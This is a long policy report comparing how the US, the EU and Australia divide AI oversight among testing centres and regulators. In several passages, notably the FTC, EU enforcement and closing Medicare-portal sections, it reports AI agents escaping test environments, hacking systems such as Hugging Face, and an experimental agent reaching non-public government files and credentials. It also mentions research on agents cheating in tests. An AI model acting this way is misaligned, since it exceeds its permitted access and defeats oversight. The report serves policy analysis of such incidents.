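| Attacks on government networks and infrastructure | CISA | Binding directives to civilian federal agencies, advice to companies | Yes, through Homeland Security |
| Exports of sensitive technology | Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department | Export licences and penalties | Yes |
| Medical devices | FDA | Authorisation and recalls | No |
| Cars | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Safety standards, recalls and fines | No |
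| Unfair or deceptive business practices | FTC | Investigations and lawsuits | No |
| Discrimination at work | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Investigations and lawsuits | No |
| Consumer lending | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and banking regulators | Rules, inspections and penalties | No |

Lutnick's list of partners began with the word "including", so the centre is free to work with regulators he did not name. That would take staff time, though, and the centre has about $10 million a year.

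### Self-driving cars

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and do not need approval from NHTSA, the car safety regulator, before selling them. NHTSA then tests some models, investigates defects and can order recalls. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts its crash tests with the testing of AI models. NHTSA runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets standards. Crash tests cannot show what a driving program will do when a child runs out between parked cars, so for automated driving NHTSA relies heavily on reports from the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving such systems.

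The reports matter because the regulator often knows only what the company tells it. In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It recalled 950 cars the following month to correct the software, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

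The AI centre has no evident part in this. Its list of partners does not include the Transportation Department, and a fault in a driverless taxi is not normally a threat to national security. NIST researches how to measure automated vehicles, but separately from the centre. When the Commerce Department did address a national security risk from cars, it acted through a different part of its organisation, the Bureau of Industry and Security. In January 2025 the bureau adopted a rule that bars companies from selling cars with Chinese or Russian automated driving software, starting with the 2027 model year.

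This division makes sense for a specialised driving program, because NHTSA knows roads and crashes and the centre does not. It would work less well if several manufacturers built their systems on one general-purpose model. If that model misread a temporary road sign, NHTSA would see scattered crashes involving different makes of car and might take months to connect them. The centre, by contrast, already has agreements with the likely developers. It has also published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, which would interest a car regulator deciding how far to trust a company's simulations.

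### The security agencies move in

Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The three bodies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for new models.

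The other three must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, among other bodies, but the order does not mention the centre. The order concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. The centre remains the obvious body to test that model, but no comparable scheme supports its work.

Another part of the order goes further into particular sectors than the centre's remit does. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find software weaknesses, check them and coordinate repairs. CISA was to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to defensive tools, in some cases including the powerful models themselves.

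The Bank of England worried in July that firms would cause outages by rushing to install fixes. By November, American firms had experienced this. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes a series of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies, caused by fixes for weaknesses that AI had found. It is not clear whether the clearinghouse handled any of those fixes.

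Within days of the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also from the Wall Street Journal. White House officials also told it to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

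Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. NIST does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt was not complete. On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring the uplift AI gives its users, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The centre can therefore still publish methods and its findings on at least one foreign model. The public depends more on what developers choose to publish for information about the American models that most Americans use.

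### The FTC inquiry, the accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started weeks earlier. It is separate from the study of companion chatbots that the FTC began in 2025.

The FTC has no general authority to decide that a model is too dangerous to release, but it can act against a company that misleads the public. If a developer advertised strong safeguards while its staff knew that its agents were escaping from test environments, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. Its power to demand documents would complement the centre's technical knowledge. It would be odd if the FTC's lawyers examined claims about safety testing without consulting the centre, but there is no public information on whether they have done so.

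The day before the FTC's confirmation, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking other computers in unintended ways.

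By early December the companies had said they would set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that a committee to judge whether they were keeping to the accord would meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz. In November the administration had still not explained how it would check the companies' progress. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked the Associated Press "what role does government testing actually play in that scenario?" The companies' auditors could make the centre less necessary, or they could use methods that the centre wrote.

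Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, and officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice-President JD Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would also take part. These accounts do not mention Lutnick, whose department contains the centre. Of the bodies represented in the force's leadership, only the FTC has broad consumer protection powers. Its chairman now helps to run the president's AI strategy while his agency investigates the companies that the strategy is meant to help.

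The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on how far the federal government should oversee it. If the period runs from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), from the conservative news site Townhall, adds that the Force will review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and other AI failures, and recommend ways to respond better, including under agencies' existing powers. That review could lead to formal referrals between the centre and the regulators.

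On 12 October, Scott Kupor, the Force's vice-chair, suggested that auditors might report to companies' boards while the government kept the ability to verify their findings and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also pointed to existing product liability law, which families suing chatbot companies already rely on, as a way to hold developers accountable.

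### Who decides what the centre works on

Formally, the centre still answers to Lutnick through the head of NIST, who is also the centre's acting director. He took that role because two directors had left within months. The White House asked the first, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign in April, days after he started, and some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months.

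In practice the White House gained influence over the centre, though it is hard to tell from outside exactly how. Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly: Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters, repeating a report by The Information, a technology news site, dated the invitation to around April. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to the two men. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts come from unnamed officials, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

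Then Cairncross lost his job. Trump's choice to replace him, Kirsten Davies, cannot serve until the Senate confirms her, so Clayton became acting national cyber director, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. If joint control of the centre goes with the office, Clayton now shares it with Kratsios, while also overseeing the intelligence agencies and chairing the Force. This shared control is an inference from the reports, and nobody in the administration has publicly confirmed it. Developers also keep the influence that voluntary access gives them.

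If the centre ignores a risk, Congress can call Lutnick to explain why, whereas presidents often resist letting White House advisers testify, and directors of national intelligence give much of their evidence behind closed doors. Congress's power to question Lutnick may matter more from January 2027, when the Democrats take control. The courts can do little, since Trump's June order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

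### Whether a narrow remit helps

Supporters of the narrow remit can point out that the centre still exists. Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI within hours of taking office, but his administration kept the institute founded under Biden. At the time, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, took this as evidence of bipartisan support for the institute's core mission (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Few politicians will defend a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent, but any finding about political bias would upset one party or the other. A tester that avoids such disputes may find it easier to keep its funding and the companies' trust. In June 2026, OpenAI urged the government to give the centre more resources and more to do.

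OpenAI's support may also come from preferring a civilian centre that cannot block releases to testing by the NSA. If the NSA took over, security officials could delay companies' releases for reasons they would not disclose.

The critics' main complaint is that risks outside national security get too little attention. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter that needed secrecy, which overshadowed the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The agencies responsible for those risks have faced staff cuts or orders to do less. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group but there is no proof of intent. Software that ranks job applicants usually discriminates in this way. The same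 month the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff, and the matter went to court.

Widening the centre's remit would not make an unwilling regulator act. If the centre reported bias in a popular model, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could still do nothing. But state attorneys general and lawyers for rejected job applicants could use the published finding. Under the present remit, they have to pay for the tests themselves, usually without access to the underlying model.

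The events of 2026 also weaken the claim that a narrow remit keeps the centre safe from politics. It had given up the subjects that most divide the parties, and it still lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Once Mythos had alarmed the White House, the NSA and the Treasury had a stronger claim to the subjects that remained. When security officials wanted more say over model testing, the centre's best-known defenders were the companies it tested. The FDA, NHTSA and the banking regulators had little reason to object, because the centre had never done much work for them.

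## The EU AI Office and national regulators

The British institute and the American centre test models only with developers' consent, and neither can punish a company. In the European Union (EU), the law divides AI supervision between bodies, and the central body can fine developers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the EU AI Act in June 2024. It puts the AI Office in Brussels in charge of general-purpose AI models, while authorities in the 27 member states supervise most finished AI systems. In July 2026 Parliament and the Council transferred some of the national authorities' supervisory work to Brussels.

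The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the AI Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. The commissioners therefore answer to the European Parliament for the Office's work, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can review its decisions.

### Powers over models

A company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control. Threats to fundamental rights include discrimination,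 a subject that British ministers told their institute not to focus on.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers over developers:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may evaluate when documents do not settle whether a developer complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
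3. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first three are formally requests, but a developer that refuses one risks the fine. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

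The Commission's power to demand access is weaker before a model's release, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission would therefore probably struggle to examine models that companies use only internally, which worried the British institute's directors in November.

The AI Office both conducts technical evaluations and enforces rules. Araujo and colleagues argued that combining these roles may make rules sounder but companies harder to work with. A developer that shares a worrying test result with the AI Office gives evidence to a body that may later fine it.

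### Powers over AI systems

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority to check AI systems on sale. It must also name a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess products before sale. Article 70 requires each country to choose one market surveillance authority as its single contact point for companies, citizens and the Commission.

The authorities' main work under the Act will be supervising high-risk systems. These include certain AI systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, and systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. An authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and can obtain its source code if other checks have failed. It can order a company to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it.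 Under Article 82, it can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The heaviest fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

Articles 70, 74 and 75 divide the systems among these bodies.

| AI system | Supervisor | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system in a product under EU safety law, such as a medical device | The authority that already checks that product | Article 74(3) |
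| High-risk system that a bank or insurer supplies or uses for its financial services | National financial supervisor | Article 74(6) |
| High-risk system for policing, border control, courts or elections | Data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions | Article 74(8) |
| System that an EU institution supplies or uses | European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 74(9) |
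| System from a company that also developed the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions | Article 75(1)(a) |
| System that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b) |
| Other systems | The market surveillance authority that the country has named | Article 70 |

Article 74 mostly assigns oversight to authorities with relevant expertise. A banking supervisor already inspects banks and can judge a credit model alongside the rest of a bank's lending. Data protection authorities know less about policing, but they are independent of the police. Countries can assign oversight of financial AI systems or safety-regulated products to a different authority if they ensure that it coordinates with the sector's regulator. A bank with branches in two countries could therefore answer to a financial supervisor in one and an AI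 regulator in the other.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025. The institutions agreed to it on 6 May 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and it appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old wording beside the new.

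The largest change was to Article 75. It already gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same company had developed both the system and its model, but it did not exclude national authorities. Now the AI Office alone supervises these systems. Its powers also cover cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary. The AI Office's powers also extend to AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

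The Omnibus gave the Office stronger powers for this work. The Office can inspect business premises, order a company to keep data and explain its systems, and impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. The Commission also became responsible for any independent assessment that such a high-risk system needs before sale, though it must delegate the assessment to approved organisations.

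Parliament and the Council made four exceptions to the rule for companies that build on their own models. National authorities still supervise systems related to products under EU safety law, systems in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water, and systems for the administration of justice. They also supervise systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. This last exception is badly drafted because it applies only where the systems fall under Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions alone. Read literally, it would not cover police forces or border agencies, although the legislators presumably meant it to. The four exceptions do not apply to AI in very large platforms and search engines.

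The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left Article 74 unchanged and amended Article 70 only to let national authorities also advise slightly larger companies. But Article 75(2a) gives the single contact point a new task, which is to pass on a national authority's formal request for the AI Office to investigate a developer's own system.

Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documents that companies must keep under the Act. If the documents do not show whether someone broke the law, these bodies can ask for a technical test of a high-risk system. The Omnibus requires them to request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. The power to obtain documents is no longer limited to the high-risk uses in the annex. Equality bodies can still approach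 companies directly where other laws allow it.

An equality body may have more difficulty if the AI Office holds the documents. The Office can use information it collects about AI systems under its new investigation powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, and a discrimination case is normally brought under equality law. The Omnibus does not explain how Article 77 applies given this restriction.

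In one industry, machinery, the legislators moved supervision away from the AI Act. They transferred machinery to the group of products, including cars and aircraft, to which very little of the Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the existing machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

### Three invented products

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and offers the public a chatbot built on it. The AI Office supervises the chatbot under Article 75(1)(a) and the model under Article 88, which gives the Commission sole power over general-purpose models. If an employer in Spain uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, a Spanish authority supervises the employer, because the Office supervises a system's users only if they belong to the developer's corporate group. If that authority suspects that the chatbot itself breaks the rules for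 high-risk uses, Article 75(2) requires it to evaluate the chatbot with the AI Office.

This division would have avoided the gap Ofcom found with the standalone Grok service. Under Article 75 the AI Office would supervise Grok on X, because X is a very large platform, and the standalone chatbot, because xAI built both it and its model. From 2 December 2026 the Act also bans AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making child sexual abuse images or intimate images of people without their consent.

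The Office can do less for a teenager who confides in a chatbot for months. The Act does not class ordinary conversation as a high-risk use. It requires the developer to tell users they are talking to a machine, and it prohibits manipulation that causes significant harm, including by exploiting a user's age. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also address large-scale harmful manipulation. But a chatbot that merely encourages dependence may break none of these rules, even though it is clear which authority supervises it.

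The second product is a loan-approval tool that a bank builds on another company's model. The bank did not develop the model, so Article 75(1)(a) does not apply. The national financial supervisor is responsible for the tool under Article 74(6), while the AI Office is responsible for the model. If the bank had trained the model itself, the financial supervisor would still be responsible for the tool because of the exception for financial institutions.

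The exception for systems that financial institutions provide would not apply if the model's developer made the credit scorer and sold it to the bank. The AI Office would supervise the developer, and the financial supervisor would oversee the bank's use of the tool. A rejected applicant who suspected discrimination could complain to the financial supervisor, but the AI Office might hold the evidence about how the developer built the tool.

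The third product is a hospital scanner whose software marks possible tumours. The authority that checks medical devices is responsible for it under Article 74(3). That authority would still be responsible if the manufacturer had built the software on its own general-purpose model, because Article 75(1)(a)(i) exempts products under EU safety law. Where medical device law already has equivalent procedures for dealing with a dangerous product, the authority follows them. The manufacturer reports deaths and injuries under medical device law. It uses the AI Act's reporting system only for breaches of fundamental rights, which might include software that misses more tumours in one ethnic group.

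The scanner and the credit scorer might be built on the same faulty model. The medical device authority and the financial supervisor may not know about each other's investigations, but both can ask the AI Office for information about the model, and someone there could notice the connection. This would be harder in Britain, where the FCA would have to think to tell the MHRA.

### How matters reach the AI Office and come back

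The British institute can decide informally whether to tell a regulator about a finding, while the EU's AI Act sets out how national and European authorities pass information to each other, in some cases with deadlines.

| Who starts | What they can do | Response | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the Office's sole supervision | Ask the AI Office to act | The Office must announce its intention to act, or give reasons for refusing, within four months | Article 75(2a) |
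| National authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model | Ask the AI Office to enforce access | The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days | Article 75(3) |
| National authority that needs action on a model | Ask the Commission to use its powers over developers | No deadline | Article 88(2) |
| Company that builds products on a model | Complain that the developer has broken the Act | No deadline | Article 89(2) |
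| Scientific panel | Send a formal alert about a model | The Commission may investigate after informing the AI Board | Article 90 |
| Provider of a high-risk system under the Office's sole supervision | Report a serious incident, normally within 15 days | The Office must promptly inform one national authority | Article 75(1a) |

A request under Article 75(2a) must name the company, describe the facts and give solid reasons for suspecting a breach. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request but can still refuse it. Under Article 75a, a national authority can also send a request based on mere suspicion, without going through the contact point. The four-month deadline does not clearly apply to that request, so a careful authority will probably use Article 75(2a) instead.

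Incident reports may not reach the authority in the country where the harm occurred. Suppose a hiring tool supervised by the Office seriously harms someone in Portugal, and its developer's European representative is in Ireland. Article 75(1a) requires the Office to inform the Irish authority. Under the ordinary rule, the Portuguese authority would have received the report directly, but Article 75(1a) does not guarantee that it will be informed.

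Companies that build on another firm's model may be the first to notice a fault in it. They have a right to complain, but must state the facts, which rules they think the developer broke and why. Many will hesitate because they depend on the developer for the technology they sell. A patient or borrower has no equivalent right to complain about a model, though anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account but need not investigate it. Financial Express reports that the Commission has also opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches and another for whistleblowers at AI companies.

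The Commission selects the experts on the scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers. They can alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk, which would subject its developer to the stricter duties. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. Member states can call on the panel's experts to help with their own enforcement, although they may have to pay.

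The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises the Commission and the national authorities but cannot order anyone to act. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat, must consult the Board before evaluating a model, and must inform it of measures against a developer. The Board also gives opinions on the panel's alerts and has a standing group in which market surveillance authorities compare cases.

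The Board is also the most likely way for a warning about a model to reach a hospital or banking regulator that has not asked for one. The Act's section on enforcement against model developers contains no general duty to warn the regulators of products that use a model. A Board member who learned that the Office was investigating a model would have to think to alert the hospital and banking regulators in their own country, so this route is only slightly more dependable than the British one.

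### The first months of enforcement

At the end of July 2026, the Commission announced that it had added 38 people to the AI Office to monitor companies, according to Financial Express. A few weeks later, the Office wrote to more than 30 companies about training data alone. Its new tasks also include supervising developers' own chatbots and the AI in Europe's largest online platforms. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but sets no staff number and leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process.

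The Office also lacks some of the testing capacity that the British institute has had for years. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that in July the Commission proposed an EU centre of expertise to evaluate the hacking abilities of advanced models. The centre should begin work in 2027 and will help the Office assess models before or as they reach the European market. Until then the Commission can appoint outside experts, but its own testing staff is limited compared with its legal powers to test.

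The AI Office could not yet enforce anything when its relations with developers were first tested. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about hacking incidents involving their models before announcing them publicly. On 31 July an official said that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission would decide whether to follow up more formally, according to Reuters. Another official argued that the incidents showed why developers needed to monitor their systems.

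The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. Some of the requests covered how developers protected their models, used independent evaluators and monitored models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers about security and copyright, but she did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She has reportedly confirmed that some of the recipients make the world's most advanced models.

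The other requests went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. Mondaq reports that these companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law. The summaries help authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work, a very different concern from the pathogens and cyber-attacks that the British and American bodies focus on.

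The Office titled its letter a "Simple request for information", which Mätzler found misleading. Under Article 75a, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system can decline to answer but risks a fine for a false answer. But the Office's requests concerned models, and Article 91 requires a model's developer to supply the information requested. A developer that relied on the title and ignored the letter could face a fine.

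Requests of this kind usually come before any formal proceedings, so they do not mean that the Commission thinks the recipients broke the law. They do show that a legal duty can change what a government learns, because dozens of companies that had declined to talk to the Office had to reply to its requests.

### Delay

Countries were slower to set up their national authorities. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to publish contact details for them. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that countries had missed deadlines for setting up authorities, without naming them, and that technical standards for high-risk systems were also late. They therefore postponed the main rules for those systems. The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices moved to 2 August 2028.

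The legislators argued that without the delay, companies would face much higher costs because nobody could yet tell them how to comply. A company that makes hospital scanners, for example, cannot prove that its scanner meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. A&O Shearman notes that many people already considered the August 2026 date unrealistic when the Commission proposed the change. But governments also missed their own deadline, and the extra time they have given companies will leave people who apply for a loan in 2027 worse off.

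The delay will also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that is on the market before its new date does not have to meet the rules unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A bank, for example, could start using a credit scorer in November 2027 and keep it for years without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements. The financial supervisor can still apply banking and consumer credit law to the bank, and data protection law covers the applicant's personal data.

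### Uneven capacity and centralisation

Article 70 requires every national authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety. Small countries will find this hard because they must compete with banks and technology companies for the same people. Governments must report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' funding and staff, and the Board can discuss the reports and recommend improvements. The Article sets no penalty for a poorly staffed authority, although the Commission can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law.

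A capable authority can partly make up for weaker ones in other countries. If the Dutch authority restricts a system and tells the others, they and the Commission normally have three months to object. If no one objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate action. But people in a country with a weak authority still depend on someone elsewhere noticing the harm, which is less likely when a system works only in the local language or is used for a national benefit.

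The Omnibus reduced some of this unevenness by putting more systems under the AI Office's supervision. Parliament and the Council justified this by citing the reach of general-purpose AI and the need for coherent supervision alongside the Commission's existing powers over models and large platforms. They left national authorities in charge where specialist supervision already existed. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities remain responsible in these cases.

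Centralisation is a problem if the Office is overloaded. Before July 2026, a national authority could argue that it shared responsibility for a developer's own chatbot. It must now ask the Office to act and may wait four months for a refusal. The Office must give reasons for refusing, which makes a refusal easier to criticise, but the national authority cannot take over the case.

The Commission also has interests that a specialist regulator would not. It negotiates trade with the United States, where the largest developers are based, and it is investing in European AI through its AI Factories programme. Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. The EU treaties require the Commission to act independently of governments, but no separate board protects the AI Office from the commissioners' other priorities.

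The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the Office has enough powers and resources. The Office is part of the Commission, so this will be an internal review. By August 2029, the Commission must also report on whether the EU needs a separate agency to correct any shortcomings in enforcement. The rules for AI in medical devices will have applied for only a year by then.

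## Australia and India: institutes meant to support existing regulators

Australia and India set out their division of work in policy documents, published within a month of each other in late 2025, rather than in a binding law as the EU did. Both governments left existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields and offered them technical help from an institute. Within months, Australia had its first serious incident under this arrangement, when an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal.

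### What Australia asked its institute to do

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), released in December, stated that agencies and regulators would "retain responsibility" for AI harms in their own fields. AAP's *Transformative national AI plan set to be released* reported that the government had by then rejected the standalone AI law that former minister Ed Husic had wanted.

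The department separated upstream risks, which come from a model's abilities and the way its developer built and trained it, from downstream harms, which people suffer when someone uses an AI system. The institute studies upstream risks itself, publishes research and works with institutes abroad. For downstream harms, it gathers information and passes it to ministers and regulators, who decide what to do. The department thought regulators were "best placed" to judge harms in their own sectors. Its plan also expects the institute to help regulators uphold legal standards of fairness. British ministers had removed a similar subject from their own institute's work that February.

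Suppose the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, suspects that an app for spotting skin cancer works less well on dark skin. The TGA's staff know how to judge a medical device but may not know how to test the general-purpose model inside it. They could ask the institute whether the model was causing the problem, then use their own powers against the app's supplier. The plan suits this case well, but it sets no deadline for the institute's answer and no rule for choosing between two regulators who need the same testers at the same time.

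The government pledged A$29.9 million (about US$19.8 million) to set up the institute, according to SBS's *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* gave early 2026 as the institute's expected start date.

The institute is also supposed to look for gaps in the law. Ayres and Charlton said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would advise where legislation might need updating, but they did not set up a procedure for this. The institute can write to a minister, but the plan does not require it to publish the advice or the minister to answer. A member of parliament could not easily tell whether the institute had found no gaps or had reported several that ministers ignored.

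The two ministers also promised that the institute would be able "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The department's plan said only that the institute would support regulators in ensuring compliance. An official of the Australian Council of Trade Unions told AAP that he expected the institute to help hold technology companies accountable, but without legal powers it could do so only by giving evidence to a body that had them.

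Some AI risks had no existing regulator. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), accepted that the TGA should deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft, but objected that nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI. Between 78% and 93% of the experts in a survey it cited rated the government's measures inadequate for the risks they were asked about. The National AI Plan made the Department of Home Affairs the lead on national security policy for AI, but that role does not include supervising overseas developers.

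### The months before the breach came to light

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed direction in July 2026 and said he would legislate for national AI standards. His government created an Office of AI that month to oversee their design, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) reported that ministers also planned a digital duty of care, which would require online services to take steps to prevent harm to users.

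In August the AI Safety Institute issued its first publication, a study of AI agents that deal with agents from other organisations, including some run by unknown outsiders. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) reported that the department had commissioned the study from Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, warned that an agent may reach its goal by a shortcut its user never intended. It advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have someone approve what they do.

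Both publications described the right kind of danger, but neither body knew that an agent had got into a government system eight weeks earlier. The directorate's advice would not have prevented this, because the agent belonged to a company across the Pacific, and Services Australia, which ran the system, had not given any agent a task.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent's task was to find the government's spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, then reached non-public files on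 the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Researchers normally use that portal to look up totals. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. In early September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, visited California and met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to discuss working together. The company already knew about the breach, though Altman himself may not have. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for public tip-offs.

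In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (login details). In a blog post on 29 September, however, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. OpenAI later said it had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. After four weeks it still had the facts wrong, which is a good argument for sending a quick first notice and correcting it later.

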